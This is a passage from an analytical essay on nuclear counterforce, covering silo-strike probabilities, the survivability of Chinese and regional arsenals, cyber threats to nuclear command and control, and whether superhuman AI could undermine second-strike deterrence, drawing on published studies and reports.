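Lieber and Press (2017) give the American Minuteman III missile a miss distance of 183 metres in 1985 and a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. With a reliability of 80 per cent, this implies a lethal radius of about 233 metres. Better guidance later cut the miss distance to 120 metres, for which the same calculation gives a 74 per cent chance of destroying the silo, matching their result. Two warheads per silo would have left 42 of 200 silos intact in 1985, but only about 14 after the upgrade.

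Press later gave the improved missile a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo with two warheads, whereas two warheads with a 74 per cent chance each have a combined chance of 93 per cent. Of the 200 silos, 8 would survive at 96 per cent and 14 at 93 per cent.

Reliability matters just as much. The 2017 article gives the best American submarine-launched warhead an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, while Lieber and Press's Belfer Center brief gives it about 90 per cent. This warhead rarely misses, so the difference probably comes from the assumed reliability. The article uses 80 per cent reliability as the traditional baseline but argues that modern missiles exceed 90 per cent. With two warheads per silo, about 8 of 200 silos would survive at 80 per cent and about 2 at 90 per cent.

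### Destroying all of them

Suppose a state has 100 weapons and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 5 survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each weapon rises to 99 per cent, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each.

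If an average of m weapons survive a strike, and m is small compared with the arsenal, the chance that none survives is roughly e^(−m). This is useful for checking published results, because a figure of zero survivors may only be the result of rounding. If three warheads are aimed at each of 200 silos and each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, an average of 0.2 silos survive. That rounds to zero, but there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one silo survives.

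Large arsenals are much harder to destroy completely than small ones. According to pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a secret 1983 American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. But even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo, about 14 would have survived on average.

All this assumes failures are independent, but a single cause can save many weapons at once. The attacker's warheads might share a design fault, a set of decoys might fool every sensor, or the defender might get a warning and move all its launchers out of their garrisons. Suppose something like this happens one time in ten, and the attacker otherwise has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. When it does happen, the chance is much lower, and the table sets it so that the average over all cases stays at 95 or 99 per cent.

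| Average chance of destroying each of 100 weapons | Chance that none survives, independent failures | Chance that none survives, correlated failures | Average survivors in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 81% | 49 |
| 99% | 37% | 81% | 9 |

For a given average, correlation makes complete success much more likely, which weakens a common argument that a disarming strike is hopeless because so many separate things have to go right. But correlation also means that a strike that fails may fail badly, and in this example better missiles could never raise the chance of success above 90 per cent. The attacker would have to guess how likely the bad case is.

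Warheads on the same submarine also survive or sink together. If 100 warheads are on two submarines and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance of destroying all the warheads is 90 per cent. The chance of a complete disarming strike therefore depends much more on the number of separate targets than on the number of warheads.

### A low-casualty strike on North Korea

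Lieber and Press modelled two ways of destroying five hardened sites in North Korea, such as warhead stores or missile shelters. One used ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level, and the other used twenty 0.3-kiloton B61 bombs exploding high enough to avoid most fallout. Either attack would have a more than 95 per cent chance of destroying each site. In their simulations, run on a Pentagon fallout program, the large warheads killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. The small bombs killed about as many as a conventional operation would, provided the sites were outside cities.

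The fallout result is probably sound, because so little radioactive dust would rise that the direction of the wind hardly matters. The estimated chance of disarming North Korea is less reliable, because Lieber and Press had no public information on where the real sites are and instead chose five places around the edge of the country. If the chance of destroying each site were exactly 95 per cent, the chance of destroying all five would be 77 per cent. Even then, the strike would not disarm North Korea if it had a sixth site that the attacker did not know about.

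The accuracy of the bombs is also uncertain. Lieber and Press say that a 0.3-kiloton bomb needs a median miss distance of 10 to 15 metres to be highly effective against hard targets, and they thought the new B61-12 could probably achieve this. Press later suggested a miss distance of perhaps 30 metres. If a bomb had a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target at 15 metres, it would have only a 53 per cent chance at 30 metres under the formula, and the attacker would need four bombs per target to restore the 95 per cent chance. Their model assigns four to each site, so the attack could still work, but aircraft would have to deliver all twenty bombs over North Korea before anyone launched a missile.

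### Models of China's surviving warheads

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In the model, China disperses its mobile missiles to underground sites in a crisis, and the attacker has some chance of detecting them. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in each of those years, and had not become assured since.

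China's arsenal has grown a lot since 2010. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates about 620 warheads. The accompanying table (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, at least 132 of them mobile. But many of the new silos may be empty, since the table assigns only 150 warheads to the 320 launchers for the DF-31B, the type that appears to be used in the new silo fields. An attacker who could not tell which silos were loaded would have to hit them all. Aiming two warheads at each of these 320 silos and the 23 older ones would take 686 warheads.

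CSIS applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a larger force that it might have in 2035.

| Chinese force | Survivors of an American first strike |
|---|---|
| Silos, 2025 | None expected |
| Silos, 2035 | At most 2 to 3 missiles |
| Mobile launchers in peacetime | Very few |
| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | At most 22, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

If the attacker's failures are independent of one another, an average of two or three surviving silo missiles implies a 5 to 14 per cent chance that none survives. So by CSIS's figures, an attacker should expect at least one Chinese silo missile to survive, not counting mobile missiles.

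The model's inputs vary greatly in quality. Missile accuracy is secret, but there is a long history of tests and published estimates. Chinese silo hardness is more of a guess, and CSIS takes its figure from earlier studies. The model also assumes that half the missiles in 2035 would have their warheads fitted in peacetime, which is a guess about policy. The poorest input is the chance of detecting a dispersed launcher, since nobody outside government knows it and no one has tested it in a war against a nuclear power. It is also one of the most important. If China dispersed 100 launchers, at least 20 would survive if the attacker found 80, and at least 40 if it found 60, however accurate its missiles were.

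Launch on warning could defeat a disarming strike, because the attacker's warheads would land on empty silos. CSIS thinks China would need a more mature launch system and better warning to rely on this, and counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites. pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a response.

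According to pimpale, an attacker who struck in peacetime, before the launchers dispersed, would have only two hard tasks: finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before it could be launched. This describes the targets correctly, but a government has the least reason to start a nuclear war in peacetime, and by the time it has a reason, the other side has probably dispersed its launchers.

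An attack on China would also use up weapons that the United States might need against Russia. CSIS assumes that the United States would have to keep half its deployed arsenal in reserve for Russia, and concludes that a strike on China would use too many of the remaining weapons. War on the Rocks discusses proposals to expand the American arsenal to well over 2,000 or 2,500 warheads by putting stored ones back on existing launchers. The extra warheads could cover China's new silos but would do little against mobile missiles in the field whose locations the attacker does not know.

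### Missile defence as a last filter

A disarming strike that left a few weapons might still succeed if missile defences could stop them. pimpale counts 44 American interceptors for long-range missiles and gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. The table applies these figures to a case in which the United States fires all 44, divides them as evenly as possible among the incoming warheads, and faces no decoys.

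| Warheads arriving | Interceptors per warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 or 9 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 11 | 4 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 22 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 1 or 2 | 10 | Almost zero |

The defence goes from nearly perfect against 5 warheads to almost useless against 22. In theory, its 44 interceptors could stop the two or three Chinese silo missiles that CSIS expects to survive in 2035, but about 10 of 30 warheads from mobile launchers would get through. In CSIS's estimate, each Chinese warhead has a yield of 425 kilotons, so those ten could devastate ten cities.

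If each of 11 warheads travelled with three decoys that the defence could not recognise, the defence would face 44 objects with one interceptor for each. About five warheads would then get through instead of 0.45. The interceptors might also share a fault, in which case firing eight at the same warhead would add much less protection than the table assumes.

Press thinks improvements in missile defence are creating "real possibilities" of stopping the few weapons that survive a first strike. He points to a new American naval radar, 35 times as sensitive as older ones, which could let a few ships protect an area the size of the United States. Longer-range radar also helps a defender see whether an interceptor has hit before firing another. With 44 interceptors against 22 warheads, firing one at each and then sharing the rest among the warheads that remain would cut the average number that get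 through from 4.5 to about 2.

These are real gains, but a better radar does not add interceptors, and Press says only that progress in recognising decoys is possible. pimpale, who takes the idea of a disarming strike seriously, calls current defences grossly inadequate for it. CSIS notes that a retaliation of 30 warheads is within the range that advocates of stronger homeland defences want future systems to stop. If such systems worked, China would need more surviving warheads to pose the same threat, and its easiest response might be to add warheads and decoys.

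### How many survivors are enough to deter?

The models can estimate how many warheads would survive a strike, but not how many an attacking leader would risk facing. Estimates of how many are enough to deter an attack range from one or two to the hundreds American planners once wanted.

China long relied on what Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls first-strike uncertainty: keeping an adversary from being confident that a disarming strike would fully succeed. Wu adds that the uncertainty must be high enough to deter, and that a one in a thousand chance of retaliation might not be. Wu concludes from the 2020 modelling that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low.

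Adversaries may have refrained from attacking China during those decades for reasons other than its nuclear arsenal, such as its conventional strength or the norm against using nuclear weapons. The absence of an attack therefore doesn't prove that a few weapons that might survive a first strike are enough to deter one.

*Raising the minimum*, a paper from Defense Priorities, which favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that the United States and China can already devastate each other, so the much larger size of the American arsenal has no value. Some Chinese experts have been less confident in China's ability to retaliate. In ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, a former Chinese colonel named Wang cites unnamed American assessments that only one Chinese warhead would survive a first strike and reach the United States, but says China has since become strong enough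 to retaliate.

Wargames provide a little evidence about how much the number of warheads matters. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* describes games in which American national security professionals played both sides. Seven of the teams playing China used nuclear weapons, knowing that the United States could inflict catastrophic damage. They were just as willing to do so when they faced 1,000 American warheads as when they faced 300. This suggests that extra warheads stop mattering beyond some number, but the games provide little evidence about whether that number is 3 or 100. Players also do not have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

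The answer also depends on when the decision is made, because a risk of losing one city that would stop most leaders from striking in peacetime might not stop one who already expected a nuclear war.

### Small and regional arsenals

The warhead numbers below are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2025. They are only a rough guide to how safe each force is, because an attacker has to destroy launchers, depots and submarines rather than individual warheads.

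| State | Warheads | Likeliest nuclear-armed attacker | Geography | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | About 50 | United States | Small and mountainous, with sea on two sides | Few weapons and weak air defences |
| Pakistan | About 170 | India | Long shared border, little depth | Very short warning |
| India | About 180 | China | Large, with forces spread widely | Only occasional submarine patrols |
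| Israel | About 90 | None at present | Very small | Few bases, close together |
| France | About 290 | Russia | Direct access to the Atlantic | Few submarines at sea |
| United Kingdom | About 225 | Russia | Direct access to the Atlantic | Often one submarine at sea and no other nuclear force |

North Korea's arsenal is probably the most exposed. The country has few roads, American drones and satellites could watch much of it, and South Korea is building conventional missiles that could join an attack. Press (2022) considers a war on the Korean peninsula one of the situations in which the United States might still use nuclear weapons. American missile defences would also be most effective against the few North Korean missiles likely to survive.

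But those interceptors protect the American homeland. Seoul and Tokyo are much closer, and a surviving short-range missile could reach Seoul within minutes. An attack on North Korea's nuclear weapons would also leave its conventional artillery in place. *Lost Seoul* (Anderson and Press, 2025) examines how much damage that artillery could do to the city. It quotes Steve Bannon, then a White House strategist, who said of this threat in a 2017 interview that "there's no military solution here, they got us". The paper warns that the few public estimates of the damage are dated, so the strength of this second deterrent is uncertain too. North Korea's arsenal is easy to threaten compared with other nuclear arsenals, but attacking it could still be a disaster for America's allies.

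Pakistan has more weapons and a more capable army, but it borders its main adversary, India. Indian missiles could arrive within minutes, and few places in Pakistan are far from the border. Storing warheads apart from launchers is a particular weakness. If Pakistan kept its warheads in a dozen depots, and India knew where all of them were and had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying every depot would be about 54 per cent. Once Pakistan had moved the warheads to 100 launchers, India's chance of destroying them all would be only 0.6 per cent, even if it knew where every launcher was and had the same chance against each.

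South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, argues that India may be drifting towards counterforce. India promised in 2003 not to use nuclear weapons first, but its officials have at times questioned the pledge. It has been acquiring more accurate missiles, missiles with several warheads, radar satellites and missile defences. Some of its missiles are now stored in sealed canisters, which makes them quicker to fire. All of these capabilities could help in a strike on Pakistan's forces.

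The case is plausible but not conclusive. Almost everything on the list would also help India deter China, and the long-range Agni-V makes far more sense for China than for Pakistan, so acquiring these systems does not prove that India plans a disarming strike. India would also need continuous surveillance of Pakistan's launchers, which even the United States has found very hard to achieve. If India destroyed 95 per cent of Pakistan's 170 warheads, eight or nine would be left, and Delhi and Mumbai are within easy reach. An Indian leader might be tempted to strike during a war to limit the damage, but could have little hope of escaping retaliation altogether.

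Pakistan has little prospect of disarming India. South Asian Voices points to Pakistan's limited satellite surveillance, its lack of missiles in canisters and the huge area over which India's forces are spread. China could threaten India more seriously because it has far more warheads and satellites. India's submarines would help to protect its deterrent, but a submarine that patrols only occasionally may be in port during an attack.

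Israel's bases are so close together that a few nuclear weapons could destroy most of its land-based nuclear arsenal, but none of its main enemies currently has a nuclear weapon. Israel's diesel-electric submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles, which would give it some ability to retaliate if that changed.

Britain and France have the opposite problem from Pakistan, because their best weapons are very hard to find but very few. If Russia destroyed either country's ports and airfields and had a 10 per cent chance of sinking its only submarine on patrol, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of disarming that country. Russia's chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers would be only 0.6 per cent, even if it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. A second submarine at sea would cut the 10 per cent to 1 per cent, provided that the same tracking method did not work against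 both.

A Russian leader would still have to consider the other members of NATO. To be safe from retaliation, Russia might have to find the British and French submarines at the same time and deal with a far larger American force. A surviving British boat could fire about forty warheads, and Russia's long-established missile defence system protects only the Moscow area.

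## Could cyber and electronic attack disable nuclear forces?

A missile that survives a first strike is useless if nobody can order its launch. An attacker might therefore use computer intrusion, jamming or false signals to prevent retaliation without having to find every weapon. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that NC3 in the United States alone may consist of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

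An attacker could interfere at three points:

- Warning: if satellites and radars fail or give false readings, leaders may not learn of an attack in time to launch their silo missiles.
- Orders: leaders may be unable to reach their commanders, or crews may doubt that an order is genuine.
- Missiles: a fault in a missile or its launch equipment could keep it on the ground or send it off course.

American NC3 follows what *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the always/never rule. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. These aims can conflict, because each extra check against an unauthorised launch gives an attacker something else to disrupt.

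*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) notes that faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape loaded by mistake have all caused false warnings at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. It argues that if such failures can happen by accident, someone could probably cause them on purpose. But NORAD's staff caught these errors and recovered. An attacker would have to cause a failure at a chosen moment and keep the staff from correcting it in time.

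### Cold War plans against Soviet command

An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a NATO source, about a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. Gartzke and Lindsay describe plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack, destroy command centres, and send false orders to aircraft and submarines. They think the programme must have been meant to accompany a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Jamming alone would have achieved little, because the Soviet Union would have restored its communications and prepared to launch.

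If the documents are genuine, this is evidence that American planners took the idea seriously, but not that the plan would have worked. The public account comes from the other side's spies, and its details are sketchy.

Soviet fear of such an attack is much better documented. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses East German files on Project RYaN, which the KGB began in 1981 to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack that would "decapitate" the Soviet Union. The KGB created 300 posts for the project and compiled a catalogue of 292 warning signs, some as minor as activity in the White House parking lot.

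Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, said that Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and then became alarmed by their reports. In 1984 a senior KGB official admitted to the East Germans that "not getting deceived" by faulty indicators was a problem. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, but they show how a state that expects to lose its command system can make its own warnings less reliable.

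### North Korea's missile tests

"Left of launch" is military jargon for stopping a missile before it takes off, because earlier events appear on the left of a timeline. In 2014 President Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests, according to *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Advocates said such attacks had delayed by several years North Korea's development of a missile that could threaten American cities.

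The most striking evidence came from the Musudan, a truck-carried missile with enough range to reach Guam, which failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken* reports that North Korea had made reliable missiles for decades, and that its failures increased after the American programme accelerated. It puts the normal failure rate for development flights at 5 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the chance of at least seven failures in eight tests would be less than one in a million.

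But early American missiles failed far more often than that. In 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), the missile analyst John Schilling writes that five of the first seven Atlas flights failed. At that rate, eight launches would produce at least seven failures about 28 per cent of the time without any sabotage. Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, likewise blames North Korea's failures on new designs, and adds that many of its new solid-fuel missiles were working well.

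Schilling also thinks the failures do not look like sabotage. A saboteur would want a missile to fail far from the launch site, where North Korean engineers could not examine the wreckage, but two missiles in early 2017 failed almost immediately. North Korea's missiles are nearly isolated from outside networks and probably contain little software. Schilling considers the factories and the test programme more plausible targets, but expects even a successful attack on them to gain only a few years.

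The sceptics have the better case about the explosions. The US cyber programme may still have slowed North Korea down, since Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered a hunt for spies after the last Musudan failure. But the New York Times investigation itself found no significant gains from it, according to AFP's *Obama launched cyberwar to sabotage NKorea missile program* (2017).

Even if sabotage caused all seven failures, the same failure rate in a war would fall well short of disarming North Korea. If it fired 20 missiles, each with a seven-in-eight chance of failing, two or three would work on average, and the chance that none worked would be only about 7 per cent. North Korea would also be more likely to fire designs that had passed their tests.

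### Why command systems are hard to silence

An attacker who wants to block a launch order has to block every channel that could carry it. Suppose there are five channels, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one. If the channels fail independently, the chance of blocking all five is 59 per cent. If they all depend on the same flawed software, that chance could be as high as 90 per cent.

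Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states use different frequencies and software for their networks, and that some parts use no digital technology. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. However, the United States is replacing much of its analogue equipment with digital systems, and Hays warns that this creates new vulnerabilities in software, radio links and supply chains. Other states may have fewer backups. Saltini and colleagues write that India and Pakistan concentrate their command centres near their political capitals, which raises concern about single points of failure.

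Standing orders, such as the sealed letters on British submarines, also limit what an attacker can gain by cutting communications. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system designed to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the national leadership. A government can also authorise lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, as President Dwight Eisenhower did in the 1950s. This practice, called predelegation, makes retaliation harder to prevent, but it allows more people to start a nuclear war by mistake.

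An attacker could more realistically delay a launch order than block it permanently. Half an hour of confusion could keep silo missiles in the ground until the attacker's warheads arrived, which would defeat launch on warning. The delay would matter much less to a submarine, which can wait for weeks.

The attacker also can't properly rehearse the attack. Winter-Levy points out that testing malicious software on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a first strike. A model of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it, and these networks are among the most secret in the world. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time and could be discovered at any point.

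A cyber weapon can quickly become useless once it is discovered. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and came to light in 2010, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Lindsay thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but notes that doing so is operationally difficult.

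### What AI changes

By 2026 AI systems could find and exploit flaws in ordinary software with little human help. This makes it easier to search for a way into a network, so more states can try, and a state that loses its access can look for another route sooner. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible and the most uncertain way for AI to weaken NC3.

Defenders can use the same tools, and they have the advantage that they can inspect their own code and test their own networks. Winter-Levy calls it an open question which side will gain more. If defenders find flaws faster, an attacker's access won't last as long. Suppose a secret method of attack has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each month unpatched. It then has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year. If better defences cut the monthly chance to 80 per cent, the chance of lasting a year falls to about 7 per cent. An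 attacker might keep several methods ready, or feel pressure to use one before it stopped working.

AI helps much less with the other obstacles. It can't rehearse an attack on the real network, countermand a letter in a submarine's safe, or reliably work out the design of a secret, isolated system from the little that outsiders know. So the new tools make it more likely that somebody will get into some part of a state's NC3, but they do much less to make an attacker confident of preventing all retaliation.

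AI may also create new targets inside NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, while keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. That rule guards against a machine starting a war, but false data could still mislead the human. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that AI was entering nuclear systems before adequate safeguards existed, and called for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

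### When states reveal a secret capability

A government that can disable an enemy's missiles might want the enemy to know, because that could deter an attack. But the enemy could then fix the weakness. If the government only hints at what it can do, the enemy may not believe it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare this problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine built to deter any attack fails to do so because the Soviets haven't announced it.

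They argue that the choice between revealing a capability and keeping it secret depends on whether the government could replace it and how easily the enemy could counter it. CANOPY WING was an easy case for secrecy, because it offered a large advantage in war and the Soviet Union could apparently have fixed the weaknesses quite cheaply. In 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing the communications would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union.

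Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a capability if they can duplicate it and the adversary may struggle to counter it. A state can also reveal what a capability does but hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about how they worked.

The theory fits these cases, though the evidence for some of them, especially CANOPY WING, is thin. It also implies that states will usually hide cyber capabilities against NC3. If a capability depends on a flaw the adversary doesn't know about, the adversary may easily patch the flaw once it learns of it, and the capability may be hard to replace.

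Secrecy can also cause confusion inside a government. Green and Long describe classified wargames in which players learn only that some secret capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called such a capability "magic pixie dust". A president who first hears of one during a crisis would have little basis for judging how reliable it is.

### Why a secret advantage can be more dangerous

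A state can see a rival launch more radar satellites and respond by moving its missiles more often or behaving more cautiously, but it can't respond to an intrusion it doesn't know about. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this secrecy makes war more likely in a crisis. The intruder refuses to back down because it thinks it can win, while the victim stands firm because it still trusts its deterrent. The intruder can't correct the victim's mistake without losing its advantage.

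In a crisis, a state may mistakenly conclude that intruders have breached its nuclear systems, because of a false alarm or deliberate deception.

| What the target knows | NC3 is sound | NC3 is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War is more likely |
| Detects an intrusion but can't fix it | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike early | The intruder can coerce, or the target may strike early |
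| Detects an intrusion and fixes it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

They think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to succeed in hacking the weak one, which is less likely to notice.

Unlike visible weapons, a capability that nobody suspects doesn't provoke an arms race, but this advantage lasts only while the secret is complete. North Korea learned from reports of the left-of-launch programme that its missiles might be compromised, but not how. Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, warn that such attacks may make a state more likely to use its missiles. An article in the South China Morning Post calls left of launch a euphemism for counterforce and argues that it creates destabilising doubts in a new nuclear power that already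 feels vulnerable.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested some of these ideas in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team led a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams had a cyberattack that would probably disable the neighbour's NC3, some learned that the neighbour had one against them, some were in both positions and some in neither. The dispute became an invasion in the second round.

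No team used nuclear weapons in the first round. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams with only the cyberattack used them, as did 11 per cent of those with both the cyberattack and the vulnerability. No team without the cyberattack did. Overconfidence seems to have been a large part of the reason. Of the 43 teams that planned counterforce campaigns in the second round, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had no such attack still included one in their plans.

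Teams that knew they were vulnerable were often more cautious, which supports Gartzke and Lindsay's view that a hidden weakness can be more dangerous than a known one. The evidence is limited, though. If the teams were divided evenly, 21 per cent is about six teams. No team faced a live opponent, and the game gave teams a more effective cyberattack than a real state would probably have.

Knowing about a vulnerability was also risky, because it led some teams to automate their nuclear forces or predelegate authority to launch. One team told its lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. If a state had given such orders, a cyberattack intended to stop it from launching nuclear weapons could instead trigger a launch.

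## Would superhuman AI end the second strike?

Submarines and missile trucks can still hide because finding them means solving several hard problems at once, each requiring years of research and a lot of money. Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, means AI that far exceeds the best people at research, planning and engineering. It might solve these problems together within a few years. Other writers make similar arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match or outperform people at most kinds of work.

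### The case that it would

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a state with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. He imagined billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. In his scenario, better sensors would locate the rival's submarines and missile trucks, mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage its weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. He expected a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance, and thought a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

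Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a model. In that war, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. But the same coalition had no confirmed success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, so a lead that destroys an army in the open may not be enough to find hidden missiles. He also cites reports that Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of 300 Iranian missiles, but if those missiles had been nuclear, the 1 per cent that got through would have meant three nuclear explosions.

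In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired, around 2080.

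This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It makes a good case that navies plan too slowly for a world of very fast research, but it might greatly overstate how much a century of progress would add to detection range. Seawater will still absorb light and distort sound in 2040, and the same research could make submarines quieter.

In June 2026, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because of its cost, so AI could make one possible just by making known technologies cheaper. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender then has to spend ten times as much as its rival. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the cost advantage shifts to the defender.

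However, that is a hundredfold saving, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. After a tenfold saving, an interceptor would still cost as much as the missile, and the defence would usually need several for each missile.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on production and launches. If AI made the first two free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production and launch costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale responds that much of this spending also goes on desk work, or on components whose price mostly reflects engineering and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than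 $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible, but a tenfold saving across a whole military programme is still a guess.

The case is strongest when the three routes to defeating retaliation work together, because then none has to be perfect. In a longer study, Pimpale suggests that cheaper manufacturing could put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors, because most would be over other parts of the Earth when the missile launched. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. CSIS's model left China with at most 22 mobile missiles after an American first strike, so this defence might stop them all. But the essay adds that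 stopping missiles with faster-burning engines would take many times more interceptors. If it took five times as many, the defence could stop only about 12 missiles.

### The case that it would not

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think Aschenbrenner could be right but see good reasons for doubt. Nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards. The first ones contained no computing equipment, and missiles can fly with technology that 1950s engineers would recognise. The weapons are not connected to networks, so even a brilliant hacker could not attack them directly, though the systems that carry launch orders might be vulnerable. Goldstein and Salib also warn against assuming that advanced AI could do anything, which they consider the second most common mistake in this debate, after underrating AI.

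The defender doesn't necessarily need AI as good as the attacker's. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that many countermeasures are low-tech, such as driving missile trucks faster. By Li's formula, doubling a truck's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed to cover the roads it might be on. A defender with good AI could also use drones that imitate the behaviour of a missile submarine, or software that inserts fake images into a satellite feed, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The institute expects superintelligence to speed up the contest between hiding and finding, and thinks any decisive lead would probably be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

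A state that lost confidence in its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Winter-Levy mentions bombs smuggled into enemy territory in advance and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo under development that could supposedly travel thousands of miles. Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate possibility, in which a weak state threatens to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter. No missile defence could stop that, and a state might automate the threat to make it believable. These options suggest that deterrence could outlast the loss of survivable missiles, but in a much more dangerous form.

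The leader ordering the attack would also have to be almost certain that it would work. Nikita Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and nobody could test the whole plan first. Superhuman AI might make this harder, because its reasoning could be too complicated for the president's advisers to check. But an AI with a long record of correct predictions might earn more trust than any human adviser, although that record would come from easier problems than finding every weapon of a state that was trying to deceive it.

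Winter-Levy also notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate it. This is evidence that a military advantage doesn't automatically lead to an attack, but it is weaker evidence of what leaders would do if they thought their advantage was about to disappear or a rival would soon have superintelligence too.

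### How long a lead would have to last

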